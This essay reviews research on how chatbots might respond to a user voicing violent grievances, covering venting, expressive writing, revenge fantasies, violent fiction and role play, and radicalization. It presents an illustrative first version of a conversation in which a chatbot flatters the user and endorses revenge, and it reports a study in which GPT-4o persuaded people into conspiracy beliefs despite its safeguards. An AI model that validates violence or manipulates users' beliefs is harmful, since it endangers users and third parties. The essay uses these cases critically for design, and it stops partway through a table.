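*Emotional support through AI* (Hu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up with 279 people that tested whether it matters who they think is replying. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers led half the participants to believe a person had written them. Stress and loneliness fell, and feelings of support rose, by similar amounts in both groups. Every participant vented, so some of the improvement may have come from the passage of time. That could also explain why loneliness improved here but not in the first trial, which compared the chatbot with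 a journal.

People's expectations of an AI may still affect how they respond to its sympathy. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies with 3,341 participants on support after minor slights, such as a rude remark. They found that people's initial beliefs about whether an AI can have experiences shape how they respond to its support.

Both of Hu's trials report participants' feelings and how supported they felt, but not aggression, a wish for revenge or an intention to hurt anyone. A company therefore couldn't cite them as evidence that venting to its chatbot makes violence less likely.

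### One conversation in two versions

Suppose the fired man writes again that he keeps imagining hurting his former boss. In the first version, the chatbot answers that anyone who had given a company nine years would feel the same. He mentions that the boss read the decision from a sheet of paper, and the chatbot calls that contempt. He recalls two older slights, and the chatbot says the boss had been pushing him out for years. He writes that his life is over, and the chatbot adds that the boss has surely forgotten his name by now. Finally he writes that somebody should punish the boss, and the chatbot replies that nobody could blame him.

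The chatbot's first four replies seem sympathetic, but they give him three grievances he didn't start with (the contempt, the campaign and the boss's indifference), and its fifth endorses revenge. No listener in these experiments behaved quite like this. The unhelpful ones were passive or only sympathetic. Since they failed to reduce anger, we can infer, though the experiments didn't test it, that a listener who supplies new reasons for anger is unlikely to do better.

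The second version starts from the same message.

1. The chatbot writes, "You sound furious, and losing a job like that would shake most people. Do you think you might act on these thoughts?" It acknowledges the feeling first because dismissal increased distress in the experiment by Greville-Harris and colleagues. It asks about intent because research on suicide found no harm in a direct question.
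2. He answers that he won't do anything, then describes the meeting and the sheet of paper. "I can see why that stuck with you. What have the weeks since then been like?" This moves him from the scene to the wider situation, as the more helpful prompts did in *When chatting about negative experiences helps-and when it hurts*.
3. He writes that the rent is due on Friday and that he hasn't told his brother he is out of work. "So you've been dealing with this alone. Do you know whether the decision was his, or did it come from above him?" Baer's team found that reframing by a friend softened anger at an unfair authority. The chatbot puts it as a question because it doesn't know the answer.
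4. He accuses the chatbot of defending the boss. "I wasn't there, and he may have treated you badly. I still don't think hurting him would get back anything you've lost." Here it admits what it can't judge but doesn't give way on violence, which is the failing Dohnány and colleagues warned about.
5. He writes that he is just tired. "Then leave him out of the next hour. Could you call your brother, tell him about the job and get something to eat? We can work on the rent tomorrow." The suggestion brings in a person because the students in the first trial by Hu and colleagues felt no better supported after talking to a chatbot. It also gives him something other than the boss to think about, which reduced aggression in the laboratory.

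If he had answered yes to the first question, or named a day and a place, the chatbot should have skipped the remaining replies and focused on getting him to people who could help. Nobody has tested these five replies as a sequence, and a real person might stop answering after the third.

### Whether a challenge breaks trust, and when it comes too soon

A reasonable objection to the third and fourth replies is that a man who feels that everyone has turned against him may see any disagreement as one more betrayal. He could then close the chat, and the chatbot would lose whatever influence it had.

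The available evidence suggests that the risk depends on what the listener challenges. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, reframing had no detectable effect on how close guests felt to their friends, with average ratings of 6.43 out of 7 for friends who sympathized and reframed and 6.50 for friends who only sympathized. In the arithmetic experiment, people pulled back when the experimenter called their feelings excessive. Xi Tian and colleagues likewise argue that a friend needs to feel validated whichever approach the listener takes, as Reynolds (2020) reports in *When a friend is upset, validating their feelings*. A chatbot can therefore question the man's conclusion with less risk than it can question his anger.

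But the friends in that experiment had years of goodwill to draw on, and a chatbot may have had only two minutes with the user. Some users will leave if it doesn't agree with them. Agreeing that the boss deserves to be hurt might keep a user talking, but it defeats the purpose of keeping him there, which is to make violence less likely.

Timing can reduce the risk. Nils and Rimé suggest offering sympathy first and reframing later because, they write, people want comfort and hold to their first view soon after an upsetting event, but become more open to another view with time. Their experiment did not test this order over time, and viewers benefited from reframing within minutes of the film. But a film about strangers is easier to see differently than one's own dismissal, so the advice is still sensible for a man who lost his job that afternoon.

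Reframing comes too soon if the man hasn't yet been able to say what happened, if he is so angry that he treats every sentence as an attack, or if the chatbot knows too little to suggest another explanation. It is also too soon if the person he wants to hurt may be hurting him. Someone whose partner beats them needs help getting safe before anyone asks them to consider the partner's point of view. In each case, the chatbot can acknowledge the feeling, ask one more question about the situation, and try reframing again a few messages later.

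The chatbot can wait until tomorrow to discuss the boss's motives, but it should disagree with violence right away. If the man writes tonight that the boss deserves to be hurt, a reply that offers only sympathy can easily seem like agreement.

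## Handling requests to write about or act out violence

Instead of a conversation, the fired man might ask the chatbot to help him write down his feelings, to write a story in which a clerk kills his manager, or to play his boss while he acts out his revenge. A filter for violent words would treat the last two requests the same way, and might pass or block the first depending on how he phrased it. The evidence on writing and on imagined revenge suggests that each request needs a different reply.

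### What expressive writing is

People who recommend writing about violent feelings often have *expressive writing* in mind, a procedure the psychologist James Pennebaker developed in the 1980s. *Research on Expressive Writing in Psychology* describes the first study, which Pennebaker ran with Sandra Beall. They randomly assigned 46 healthy students to four groups, all of which wrote for 15 minutes a day on four consecutive days. One group wrote about trivial topics. The other three wrote about a traumatic event, covering only the facts, only their feelings, or both. Over the next six months, the students who had covered both made fewer visits to the health center.

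The instructions for expressive writing have changed little over time. Participants write about their "deepest thoughts and feelings" for 15 to 30 minutes a day over several days, without worrying about spelling or grammar, and the researchers promise to keep the writing confidential. Many studies also ask people to write about the same event throughout, according to *Changes in language use mediate expressive writing's benefits*.

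Nobody has settled why this would help. *Effectiveness of Expressive Writing in the Reduction of Psychological Distress* lists several proposed mechanisms, which could work together:

- The writer stops holding back an emotion.
- The writer reorganizes the event into an account that makes sense.
- The writer gets better at regulating emotion.
- The writer faces the memory until it loses some of its force.

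The first of these resembles the catharsis hypothesis, but an experiment by Sonja Lyubomirsky and colleagues suggests that dwelling on an event isn't enough. They had some students write about their worst experience and others only think about it, for the same amount of time. Four weeks later, according to *The Health Benefits of Autobiographical Writing*, the writers reported better health and more satisfaction with their lives. Both groups had faced the memory, so the difference probably came from putting it into sentences.

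The average benefit of expressive writing is small. An early meta-analysis of 13 studies put it at 0.47 standard deviations, according to *The Utility of Verbal Therapy for Pediatric Cancer Patients and Survivors*. Frattaroli then pooled 146 randomized studies in *Experimental disclosure and its moderators* (2006) and found an average correlation of 0.075, equivalent to about 0.15 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person who did the writing would be better off than one who didn't about 54% of the time. Later reviews disagree about whether the benefit is real. *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects* counts three meta-analyses that found a benefit and three that found none. Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress* lists a 2019 meta-analysis as favorable and a 2018 one as not.

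These studies measured health and mood, not violence. They tested a brief, private task in which people wrote about their own feelings and received no reply. A chatbot that answers every paragraph is different, so a company can't use this research to show that confiding in its product is good for people. The chatbot could instead suggest the task the studies tested by saying, "You could try writing for fifteen minutes about what happened and how it felt, somewhere private, and then stop. You don't have to show me."

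### Writing about someone who hurt you

Expressive writing studies cover all kinds of misfortune, including those that are nobody's fault, whereas the fired man has someone to blame. McCullough, Root and Cohen (2006), in *Writing About the Benefits of an Interpersonal Transgression Facilitates Forgiveness*, asked 304 students to recall the last time someone they knew had hurt them. Most named a romantic partner or a friend, and 1% named an employer. The researchers randomly assigned them to write for 20 minutes about the harm, about anything good that had come of it, or about their plans for the next day. The students then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I'll make him/her pay".

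| What the students wrote about | Wish for revenge (average 0, standard deviation 1) |
|---|---|
| Good consequences of the event | −0.31 |
| The harm and their feelings about it | 0.06 |
| Plans for tomorrow | 0.25 |

Students who wrote about good consequences wanted revenge less than the other two groups did. Those who wrote about the harm did not differ reliably in this from those who wrote about tomorrow. This is evidence against catharsis, since the researchers had told the harm group to "let go" and hold nothing back. It should also reassure designers somewhat that 20 minutes of candid writing about a grievance didn't make students more vengeful.

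In the rumination experiments, by contrast, writing about their emotions kept students angry. Timing may explain the difference. Those experiments provoked people and measured anger minutes later, while many of the students here were describing offenses from weeks or years before. McCullough and colleagues measured the wish for revenge only once, straight after the writing, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasted.

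Anger in the text isn't a bad sign by itself. McCullough and colleagues cite an experiment by Kent Harber and Christian Wenberg in which people who felt more anger while writing about an offense tended to feel closer to the offender afterwards.

Timing matters when a chatbot asks about good consequences. Only two students in that group could think of none, and both were writing within a day of the offense. Asking the man what he has gained from his dismissal would be insulting on the night it happened. Some months later, the chatbot could reasonably ask whether anything in his life has improved since he left.

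### Imagined revenge as rehearsal

An *aggressive script* is a remembered sequence of events that leads to aggression, such as being humiliated, confronting the person and hurting them. Gilbert and Daffern (2017) write in *Aggressive scripts, violent fantasy and violent behavior* that people typically acquire these scripts in early childhood, rehearse them and add detail, and later draw on them when they act. They add that people outside prisons and clinics commonly report rehearsing them.

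For *Aggressive Script Rehearsal in Adult Offenders*, Hosie, Dunne and colleagues (2022) questioned 94 imprisoned men in Australia. Those with a history of more frequent and severe violence imagined violence more often and imagined worse acts. They also felt anticipation and excitement while imagining it, and said their fantasies had become more severe over time. But their violence came before the interviews, so they may have been drawing on memories of real fights.

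*Results From a Non-Randomized Pilot Study* (Morrison, Fullam and colleagues, 2024) compared 28 prisoners in a program about aggressive scripts with 20 in a program about managing emotions. Aggressive behavior fell among the men in the scripts program, but they rehearsed aggressive scripts as often as before. If rehearsal drives violence, rehearsal should have fallen too. Perhaps the men had learned not to act on what they rehearsed. With so few men and no random assignment, it is also possible that the program did not cause the change.

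Twardawski, Angerl and Lobbestael (2024) ran the best experiment on the fired man's situation, reported in *The effect of aggressive fantasizing on aggressive inclinations*. They recruited 245 adults who had been treated very unfairly in the past two years and were still distressed about it.

1. Participants described the worst moment of the event.
2. A recording of about seven and a half minutes told them to close their eyes and relive the event up to that moment.
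3. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two endings. Some imagined shouting at the person, insulting them and threatening them. Others imagined saying calmly what the person had done, how it had felt and what they needed, and then making a request, such as for an apology.
4. Participants rated how angry they would be if they met the person again and how likely they would be to yell at, threaten or hurt them.

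On a scale from 1 to 6, the aggressive group averaged 2.12 and the calm group 1.62, a difference of 0.69 standard deviations. The gap was wider among people who usually express anger by slamming doors or losing their temper, and it was no smaller among people who usually control their anger.

The experiment had no neutral group, so the aggressive scene may have raised the scores, the calm one may have lowered them, or both. Average scores were low, and participants reported what they might do, not what they did. Being told to imagine threatening someone may also have made them more willing to admit to such urges. *Imagery rescripting of interpersonal transgressions* (Twardawski and Syuleyman, 2025) reports a similar result with 271 people. Those who imagined taking revenge had stronger aggressive inclinations than those who imagined forgiving, and they didn't feel more empowered. The wrong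 was fictional, and this comparison also lacked a neutral group.

### Imagined revenge in therapy

Some therapists let patients imagine attacking the person who abused them, and they report good results. They do this within *imagery rescripting*, a treatment in which a patient relives a painful memory and then imagines it ending differently. Arntz (2025), in *Imagery Rescripting*, sets out the procedure for childhood trauma:

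1. The patient closes their eyes and relives the memory as a child, up to its worst moment.
2. Someone steps into the scene and stops the abuser. In the first six sessions it is the therapist, and in the last six it is the patient's adult self.
3. The therapist keeps asking what the child needs, and the scene continues until those needs are met.
4. The scene ends somewhere safe, with something pleasant.

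Arntz has generally allowed patients to kill the abuser in the scene and has seen no harm from it. His evidence includes *Treatment of PTSD* (2007), a trial in which he and his colleagues randomly assigned 71 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder to ten weekly sessions of reliving the trauma, with or without rescripting. PTSD symptoms fell about equally in both groups, but rescripting improved anger control, hostility and guilt more, especially a month later. The trial didn't test the effect of revenge separately. Patients in the rescripting group also imagined someone protecting them, which may be what made them less angry.

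Laura Seebauer and colleagues isolated the effect of imagining violent revenge, though in healthy students instead of patients. *Revenge fantasies can be satisfying but are they also dangerous?* (Jarrett, 2013) describes their experiment, in which several dozen students watched violent film clips. After each clip, they imagined taking violent revenge on the perpetrator, stopping him without violence, or moving the victim somewhere safe. Imagining violent revenge left them no angrier than imagining nonviolent intervention, but imagining the safe place calmed them most. A day later, pictures of the perpetrators upset them equally whichever exercise they had done. The students had no grievance of their own, and the researchers didn't measure aggressive behavior.

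Taking revenge may prolong the preoccupation that people hope it will end. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*, found in three studies that people expect to feel better after punishing an offender, but that those who punish keep thinking about the offender, while those who do not punish move on. In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance*, however, argues that revenge can reduce aggressive thoughts and behavior even as it worsens a person's feelings. Both concern revenge that people actually took, so they offer little evidence about fantasies. Still, the chatbot can truthfully tell the fired man that getting even probably wouldn't stop him from thinking about his boss.

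### Why a chatbot can't borrow the therapists' results

The experiments and the therapy trial tested different activities, so their results conflict less than they seem to. An open-ended revenge scene with a chatbot lacks most of the features that might make the therapy safe.

| | Expressive writing | Imagery rescripting | Open-ended revenge role play with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | The writer's own feelings | What the victim needed | What happens to the target |
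| Who responds | Nobody | A therapist who can notice danger | A program that tends to follow the user's lead |
| Ending | A fixed time | A safe, pleasant scene | Whenever the user stops |
| Repetition | A few days | A planned course, with no practice of the new scene | As often as the user likes |
| Target | Often none | An abuser in a remembered event | Possibly someone the user could find tomorrow |

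The last row matters most for the fired man. He is imagining something he could still do, to someone whose workplace he knows, whereas a patient who imagines overpowering her father in 1985 is changing what a memory means to her.

Arntz has therapists ask what the patient sees, hears and feels, because detail deepens the experience. A chatbot playing a revenge scene would naturally ask the same questions, which could do harm by deepening the user's experience of the attack.

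Arntz also suggests being more careful when a patient has a history of losing control. If a therapist is worried about a patient, he suggests asking them to stop drinking for a while and to discuss any real plan before acting on it. A therapist who doesn't want to kill the abuser in the scene can say, "Sorry, but I'm not willing to do that", and ask for another way to punish him. A chatbot can likewise decline part of a scene without ending the conversation.

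If the man wants to act something out, the chatbot could play the boss while the man calmly says what the dismissal did to him or asks for a reference. This scene resembles the calm ending in the experiment by Twardawski and colleagues, and he might have a similar conversation in real life.

### Stories, role play and bots modeled on killers

Writing a story puts some distance between the user and the violence. He has to give characters reasons for what they do, and their actions have consequences. In role play, he acts in the first person and the chatbot reacts at once, perhaps by begging or by cheering him on. Role play is therefore closer to the guided fantasy that left people with stronger aggressive inclinations. Designers have reason to be stricter about it than about stories, although nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

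Allen (2025), in *You Talkin' to Me?*, reports that thousands of people have used chatbots modeled on real murderers, including serial killers and school shooters, on the companion chatbot platform Character.ai. He thinks most are curious, much like fans of true crime, and sees no reason to believe that these chats generally lead to violence. But he also quotes the extremism researcher Matt Kriner, who says would-be attackers have re-created the Columbine school shooters as chatbots and talked to them. People already planning an attack may seek out such bots, so this doesn't show that the bots made anyone more dangerous.

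Allen concludes that chatbots are more likely than films to push a vulnerable person towards violence, although still very unlikely to, because a chatbot adapts to the user and may remember earlier conversations, whereas a film is the same for every viewer. He uses the example of *Taxi Driver*, which obsessed the man who shot President Reagan, and notes that only one of its countless viewers shot a president. His argument rests on how the two media work, and he has no figures for how often either leads to violence.

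A violent fantasy can carry over into real life even when it is framed as fiction. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail came to believe that his AI girlfriend was an angel and that he was a Sith Lord, a villain from *Star Wars*, destined to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A British court later convicted him of treason.

Designers can let a chatbot discuss real killers without letting it impersonate them. It can explain what is known about a murderer's life, or help a novelist invent a character like him. But to play the murderer faithfully, it has to speak approvingly of his violence, and the users most likely to want that approval are his admirers. Historians and novelists lose fairly little when a chatbot refuses the impersonation, and the refusal spares the families of real victims.

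### Telling a story from a rehearsal

No study has tested how to tell whether someone is writing fiction or rehearsing an attack. The signs below are inferences from the research on scripts and threats, and each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it suggests rehearsal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The victim is a real, private person | The user could reach them | Satire, memoir or a survivor's account of abuse |
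| The setting is a place the victim really goes | Details of access serve an attack more than a plot | Many novels use real streets |
| The same scene returns with little change | Violent prisoners rehearsed more often | Writers revise |
| The plot disappears and only the harm remains | The scene no longer needs characters or a reason | Some people write short, brutal scenes |
| The user asks whether it would work in reality | A story only has to convince readers | Crime writers care about accuracy |
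| The user is excited, and each version is worse | The most violent prisoners reported both | Horror is meant to thrill |

A single warning sign should rarely change the AI's reply. But if the user asks practical questions about how to reach a real person, the AI should immediately ask directly about their intent. It should also ask a question when several signs appear together. Asking about the story is a good start, because a writer can usually explain what the scene is for, while someone rehearsing real violence may not care.

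Suppose the fired man asks for a story about a clerk who kills his manager. The chatbot should write it without a warning. If he then asks it to name the manager after his boss, the chatbot can reply, "I'll keep the manager fictional, since your boss is a real person. Is some of this about him?" If he says yes and goes back to the story, the chatbot can continue with an invented character. If he asks for the ending a fourth time, with everything before it cut, the chatbot can ask what happens to the clerk the next morning. If he wants the scene set outside his boss's house when the boss gets home, the chatbot should stop writing and ask the man whether he is thinking of going there.

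### The cost of refusing dark fiction

Murder is among the most common subjects in novels, films and games, so the simplest rule, refusing all violent fiction, would turn away many ordinary writers. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a million people ask a chatbot for violent stories and 1,000 of them are rehearsing harm to a real person. Refusing everyone would turn away the other 999,000. Suppose instead that the chatbot asks a question only when the target is a real, private person and the scene is repeated, and that both are true for 70% of the people rehearsing and 0.1% of the other writers. It would question 700 people who are rehearsing and 999 who aren't, and miss 300 who are. The 999 would lose very little, since they would be asked a question rather than refused.

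A blanket refusal would also affect people who have good reason to write about violence. A woman whose stepfather beat her may want a story in which the girl fights back, which is close to what patients imagine in rescripting. If the chatbot treats her as a threat, it repeats the message that her anger is the problem. As with other refusals, the chatbot also can't detect when a user starts naming a real person as the victim.

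## Answering beliefs that justify violence

Suppose the fired man now writes that companies like his are deliberately replacing local workers with migrants, that his boss was only carrying out the plan, and that attacking migrants would be self-defense. His anger has moved from his boss to migrants, and he has a theory that makes violence sound like a duty. A designer has to decide whether the chatbot should argue with the theory and what arguing could achieve.

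### Radical beliefs and violent acts

*Radicalization* is the process by which a person comes to hold extremist beliefs or to accept violence for a cause. Many early models represented it as a staircase, in which each belief led to a more extreme one and the last step was an attack. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) replaces the staircase with two separate pyramids, one for opinions and one for actions.

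| | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal duty to use violence | Commits illegal acts that target civilians |
| | Thinks violence for the cause is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
| | Supports the cause but not violence | Takes legal political action |
| Base | Doesn't care about the cause | Does nothing for it |

People can skip levels, and they can climb one pyramid without climbing the other. In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam was sometimes or often justified. McCauley and Moskalenko project this to about 50,000 adults in each country, and they estimate that perhaps hundreds of people act. Even if 500 of the 50,000 in one country had acted, 99% would not have.

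Others act without radical beliefs. They join a violent group for revenge, status, escape or love, and some adopt its ideology only after friends or relatives bring them in. Opportunity also matters. Humam al-Balawi, who bombed a CIA base in Afghanistan, had written violent jihadist posts for months but did not act on them until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan.

Beliefs are still some evidence of danger. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) cites a correlation of 0.30 between radical attitudes and radical behavior, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is about as strong as the correlation for having delinquent friends. But extreme opinions alone are a poor guide to how dangerous the fired man is, so the chatbot needs to ask about intent and notice signs of planning.

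### What exposure to extremist material does

Extremist material might change people's beliefs, or people who already hold extremist beliefs might seek it out. Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled 53 studies, 4 experimental and 49 observational. They examined radical attitudes (support for political violence or willingness to use it) separately from participation in such violence.

| | Correlation with radical attitudes (plausible range) | Correlation with radical behavior (plausible range) |
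|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.01 (−0.06 to 0.09) | Not pooled |
| Passive exposure to radical content online | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.33) |
| Active exposure, such as seeking it out | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.29) | 0.28 (0.21 to 0.36) |

Even if exposure caused the entire correlation of 0.24, it would account for only about 6% of the variation in people's attitudes (0.24 squared).

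The figure for passive exposure and behavior is also less reliable than it looks. It combines results from four studies, two of which measured social media use in general. The two that measured radical content averaged 0.17. Among all four, those that compared terrorists with other people averaged 0.13, while those that asked people to report their own political violence averaged 0.32.

These correlations don't establish that the material radicalized anyone. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether the exposure or the belief came first. The one longitudinal study that accounted for people's earlier beliefs found no relation between exposure and later radical attitudes. In the experiments, a single exposure increased radical attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, with a plausible range that included zero. But only one experiment used actual propaganda, a video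 from the Islamic State group. The rest mostly used news stories about charged political issues, so they provide little evidence about the effects of months of immersion. Wolfowicz and colleagues conclude that this research can't yet support a causal claim.

### Attacks on refugees when Facebook went down

Economists have found a better way to separate cause from effect. Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the flames of hate*, studied whether hostility on Facebook increased attacks on refugees in Germany. An earlier version of the paper, from 2019, sets out the method:

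1. Müller and Schwarz took records of 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017, from property damage to arson and assault, in 4,466 municipalities.
2. They measured hostility in each week by the number of posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party.
3. They estimated how exposed each municipality was from the share of its residents who were active on that page.
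4. They compared ordinary weeks with weeks when Facebook failed across the country or a local internet connection broke down.

In weeks with many hostile posts, anti-refugee incidents rose more in municipalities where more people used Facebook, but this link disappeared during Facebook outages. A server fault at Facebook is unrelated to how much people in a particular town dislike refugees, so this is much better evidence of a causal effect than a survey would be.

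Other results support the same conclusion. The AfD's posts on other subjects, such as the European Union, did not predict attacks. The link also weakened in weeks when a soccer championship or the Brexit vote dominated the news. It held when the researchers measured Facebook use by the number of local Nutella fans, a measure unrelated to politics.

Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook spread existing hostility and may have pushed some people into violence, not that it created the hatred. Their data cover towns, not individuals, so we don't know whether any attacker had read the posts. We also don't know whether the posts worked by changing beliefs, by making violence seem acceptable or by helping people organize.

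### Whether extremist forums act as a safety valve

Some researchers have proposed that extremist forums prevent violence by giving angry people something else to do. *The Virtual Jihad*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a "cathartic function" of jihadist media, through which supporters can vent their anger and feel part of the struggle without fighting in it. This argument applies the catharsis hypothesis to a movement and adds a separate idea, that making propaganda can substitute for violence by giving a person a role. *You Too Can Be Awlaki* describes the opposite process, in which extremists try to live up to their online selves in the real world.

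The best support for the safety valve comes from a comparison of people who posted on Stormfront, a large white supremacist forum. Scrivens (2022), in *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists*, studied 49 users who had been violent offline and 50 who had not, all identified by a former extremist. Scrivens and Chermak (2025), in *Understanding the Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists*, summarize this study and later ones from the same project:

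- Violent users posted much less than nonviolent ones.
- Nonviolent users wrote more ideological posts and more posts urging others to violence, and they stayed active for longer.
- Posting usually declined over time in both groups.
- Some violent users who posted little became more active just before they left, and much of what they then wrote urged others to violence.

The most prolific posters were the least violent, as we would expect if posting replaced violence, but there are other explanations. Violent extremists fear the police and hide, while nonviolent ones may see themselves as the movement's thinkers and feel free to write. The researchers also don't know when the violence happened, so some of it may have come before the posts. A prolific poster who never hurts anyone could still persuade a reader to hurt someone.

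A change in German law allows a more direct test. From January 2018, large platforms faced fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly. If posting hatred had been preventing violence, removing the posts should have led to more attacks. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) found that anti-refugee incidents instead fell by about 1% for each standard deviation increase in a municipality's AfD followers per person. The effect is small, and some people may have continued to vent on platforms that the law didn't cover. But it is evidence from real attacks, which the laboratory experiments on venting couldn't provide, against the idea that venting prevents violence.

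The drop was twice as large for incidents with several perpetrators as for those with one, which suggests that the law worked partly by making attacks harder to organize. Attitudes towards refugees did not improve, which is consistent with the two-pyramids model, in which violence can fall without a change in beliefs.

Research on incels doesn't support the safety valve idea any better. Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", are men who build an identity around their inability to find a partner, and they talk mostly in online forums. For *Predicting harm among incels (involuntary celibates)* (2024), Whittaker, Costello and Thomas surveyed 561 incels in Britain and the United States. They combined measures including angry rumination, revenge planning, hostile sexism and approval of violence into one score for harmful attitudes. Men who had more contact with other incels, such as on forums,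 tended to score slightly higher, but poor mental health and incel ideology were each more than twice as strong as predictors.

Two studies of incel forum posts partly disagree. *Incel forum users arrive angry* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on a study that found prolific users' language became more extreme over time. PsyPost's *Incel forums reveal persistent widespread misogyny regardless of user engagement* reports on another, which found no increase in misogynistic language as users took part more. The studies measured different kinds of language, so both may be right. Both found that many users already held these views when they arrived, and neither suggests that posting rid them of those views.

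If the fired man writes his chatbot a long tirade against migrants, that isn't a sign that venting is easing his anger. It isn't strong evidence that he is dangerous either, since the extremists who posted most on Stormfront were less violent than the others. A sudden change, especially towards urging action, deserves more attention than how much he writes.

### What a chatbot lacks that a forum has

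Members of a forum find friends and status there, and sometimes meet a recruiter. A chatbot can't introduce the fired man to an accomplice or praise him in front of others. If forums lead to violence mainly by bringing people together, as the larger drop in group attacks suggests, a chatbot should be less dangerous than a forum.

But forums also contain people who disagree. Members quarrel over tactics, outsiders mock them, and someone may report a threat. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, describes conversations with chatbots as "closed loops", in which a grievance can grow without interruption or correction from other people. In the fired man's case, only the chatbot can disagree with him, so if it agrees, he will hear no objection.

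The lack of company may also matter less for someone who would act alone. McCauley and Moskalenko describe one type of lone attacker as a person with a grievance, weak social ties and mental health problems, especially depression. Such a person might never have joined a group, and a chatbot could confirm their grievance even if it couldn't recruit them. They also describe a rarer type, who is socially connected and feels unusual sympathy for victims of injustice. A chatbot that kept describing the victims' suffering could strengthen this person's feeling that they must do something, even if it never mentioned violence.

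### AI conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested with 2,190 Americans whether arguing with conspiracy theorists can change their minds.

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, then rated their belief from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers randomly assigned them to three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. In one group, the model argued against the theory, answering the person's own evidence. In the other, it discussed an unrelated subject.
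3. Participants rated their belief again straight afterwards. The researchers contacted them again ten days and two months later.

Arguing with the model reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large after two months. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. Belief fell even among people who considered the theory important to who they were. The model did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

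The result has held up in later experiments. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, Boissin and colleagues (2025) worked with 955 people and told some of them they were talking to a human expert. Conspiracy beliefs fell by similar amounts either way, so what the model says seems to matter more than who people think is saying it. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions and found that it stopped being persuasive when it had to argue without facts and evidence, even if it used sympathy and clever rhetoric.

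In 2025 the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported an experiment on theories like the fired man's. Conversations with an AI reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, and people who had started with an unfavorable view of Jews came to see them more favorably. This is evidence that the method can affect prejudice as well as factual belief.

None of these experiments measured violence or tested people who were already committed to it. Most conspiracy theories, such as those about the Kennedy assassination, don't include a reason to attack a neighbor. Facts can weaken the man's factual claim that "the company replaced us as part of a plan," but no statistic can refute his moral claim that "attacking them would be justified." However, he calls the violence self-defense, so his justification depends on there being an attack to defend against. If he comes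 to doubt the plan, the justification loses much of its support. Whether he would then also give up the wish to hurt someone is untested.

### Whether people attached to violence would take part

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take a paid survey. A man who thinks violence is his duty may not agree to have his mind changed. The closest evidence on this comes from conversations between people.

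*Counter Conversations* (ISD, 2018) describes a trial in which former extremists, survivors of terrorism and counselors sent private messages to people who had expressed extremist views on Facebook. Of the 569 people contacted, 76 exchanged at least five messages. Eight of those showed signs of a positive effect, which is about one in ten of those who kept talking and 1.4% of everyone contacted. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the eight might have changed anyway. Others may have changed without saying so.

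The low numbers partly reflect the approach, since a message from a stranger who wants to discuss your beliefs is easy to ignore and may seem like a trap. Whittaker and colleagues managed to recruit incels, a distrustful group, by publishing a statement that promised not to sensationalize or demonize them, keeping their answers anonymous and paying for their time. Many participants still feared that someone would misuse their personal data, and the researchers donated the payments of 126 of them to charity.

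A chatbot has an advantage over both, because the fired man started the conversation. He may also find it easier to concede a point when no one he knows is watching. But he can leave for a chatbot that agrees with him. ISD's 2026 audit, for instance, rated 162 of 180 replies from Gab.ai's chatbot Arya as high-risk. A designer can therefore expect to reach undecided people much more often than people who have made up their minds, and the undecided group is much larger.

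### The same method can spread conspiracy beliefs

A program that can talk people out of a belief may also be able to talk them into one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) describes three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for or against it.

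A version of the model without its safeguards increased belief in conspiracy theories when it argued for them about as much as it reduced belief when it argued against them. The standard version had very similar effects, so its safeguards did little to stop it from promoting conspiracy theories. Participants also rated the AI that argued for the theory more highly than the one that argued against it, and came to trust AI more. A company that trained its model on those ratings would be rewarding it for promoting conspiracy theories.

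When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less able to increase belief. People who had come to believe a theory stopped believing it after a second conversation that corrected it. GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers had told it which side to take. Nobody gives that instruction in an ordinary conversation, but a sycophantic model could end up on the same side by agreeing with the user.

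An accurate answer can still reinforce a belief that justifies violence. The fired man could ask for a list of every crime migrants have committed in his city this year. Each item might be true, but the list would make an ordinary group look like an invading army. A better reply would also give him the comparison he left out, such as how many migrants live there and how many of them committed no crime.

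### Answering a grievance that is partly true

Extremist theories often start from something real, and a chatbot can answer the true part separately from the rest. Suppose the man's company did replace half his department with lower-paid agency workers from abroad. If the chatbot dismisses his whole account as a conspiracy theory, it is wrong about the part he knows best, and he has little reason to trust it on the rest. Accepting the whole account because part of it is true would endorse the violence too.

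| What he claims | How the chatbot can answer |
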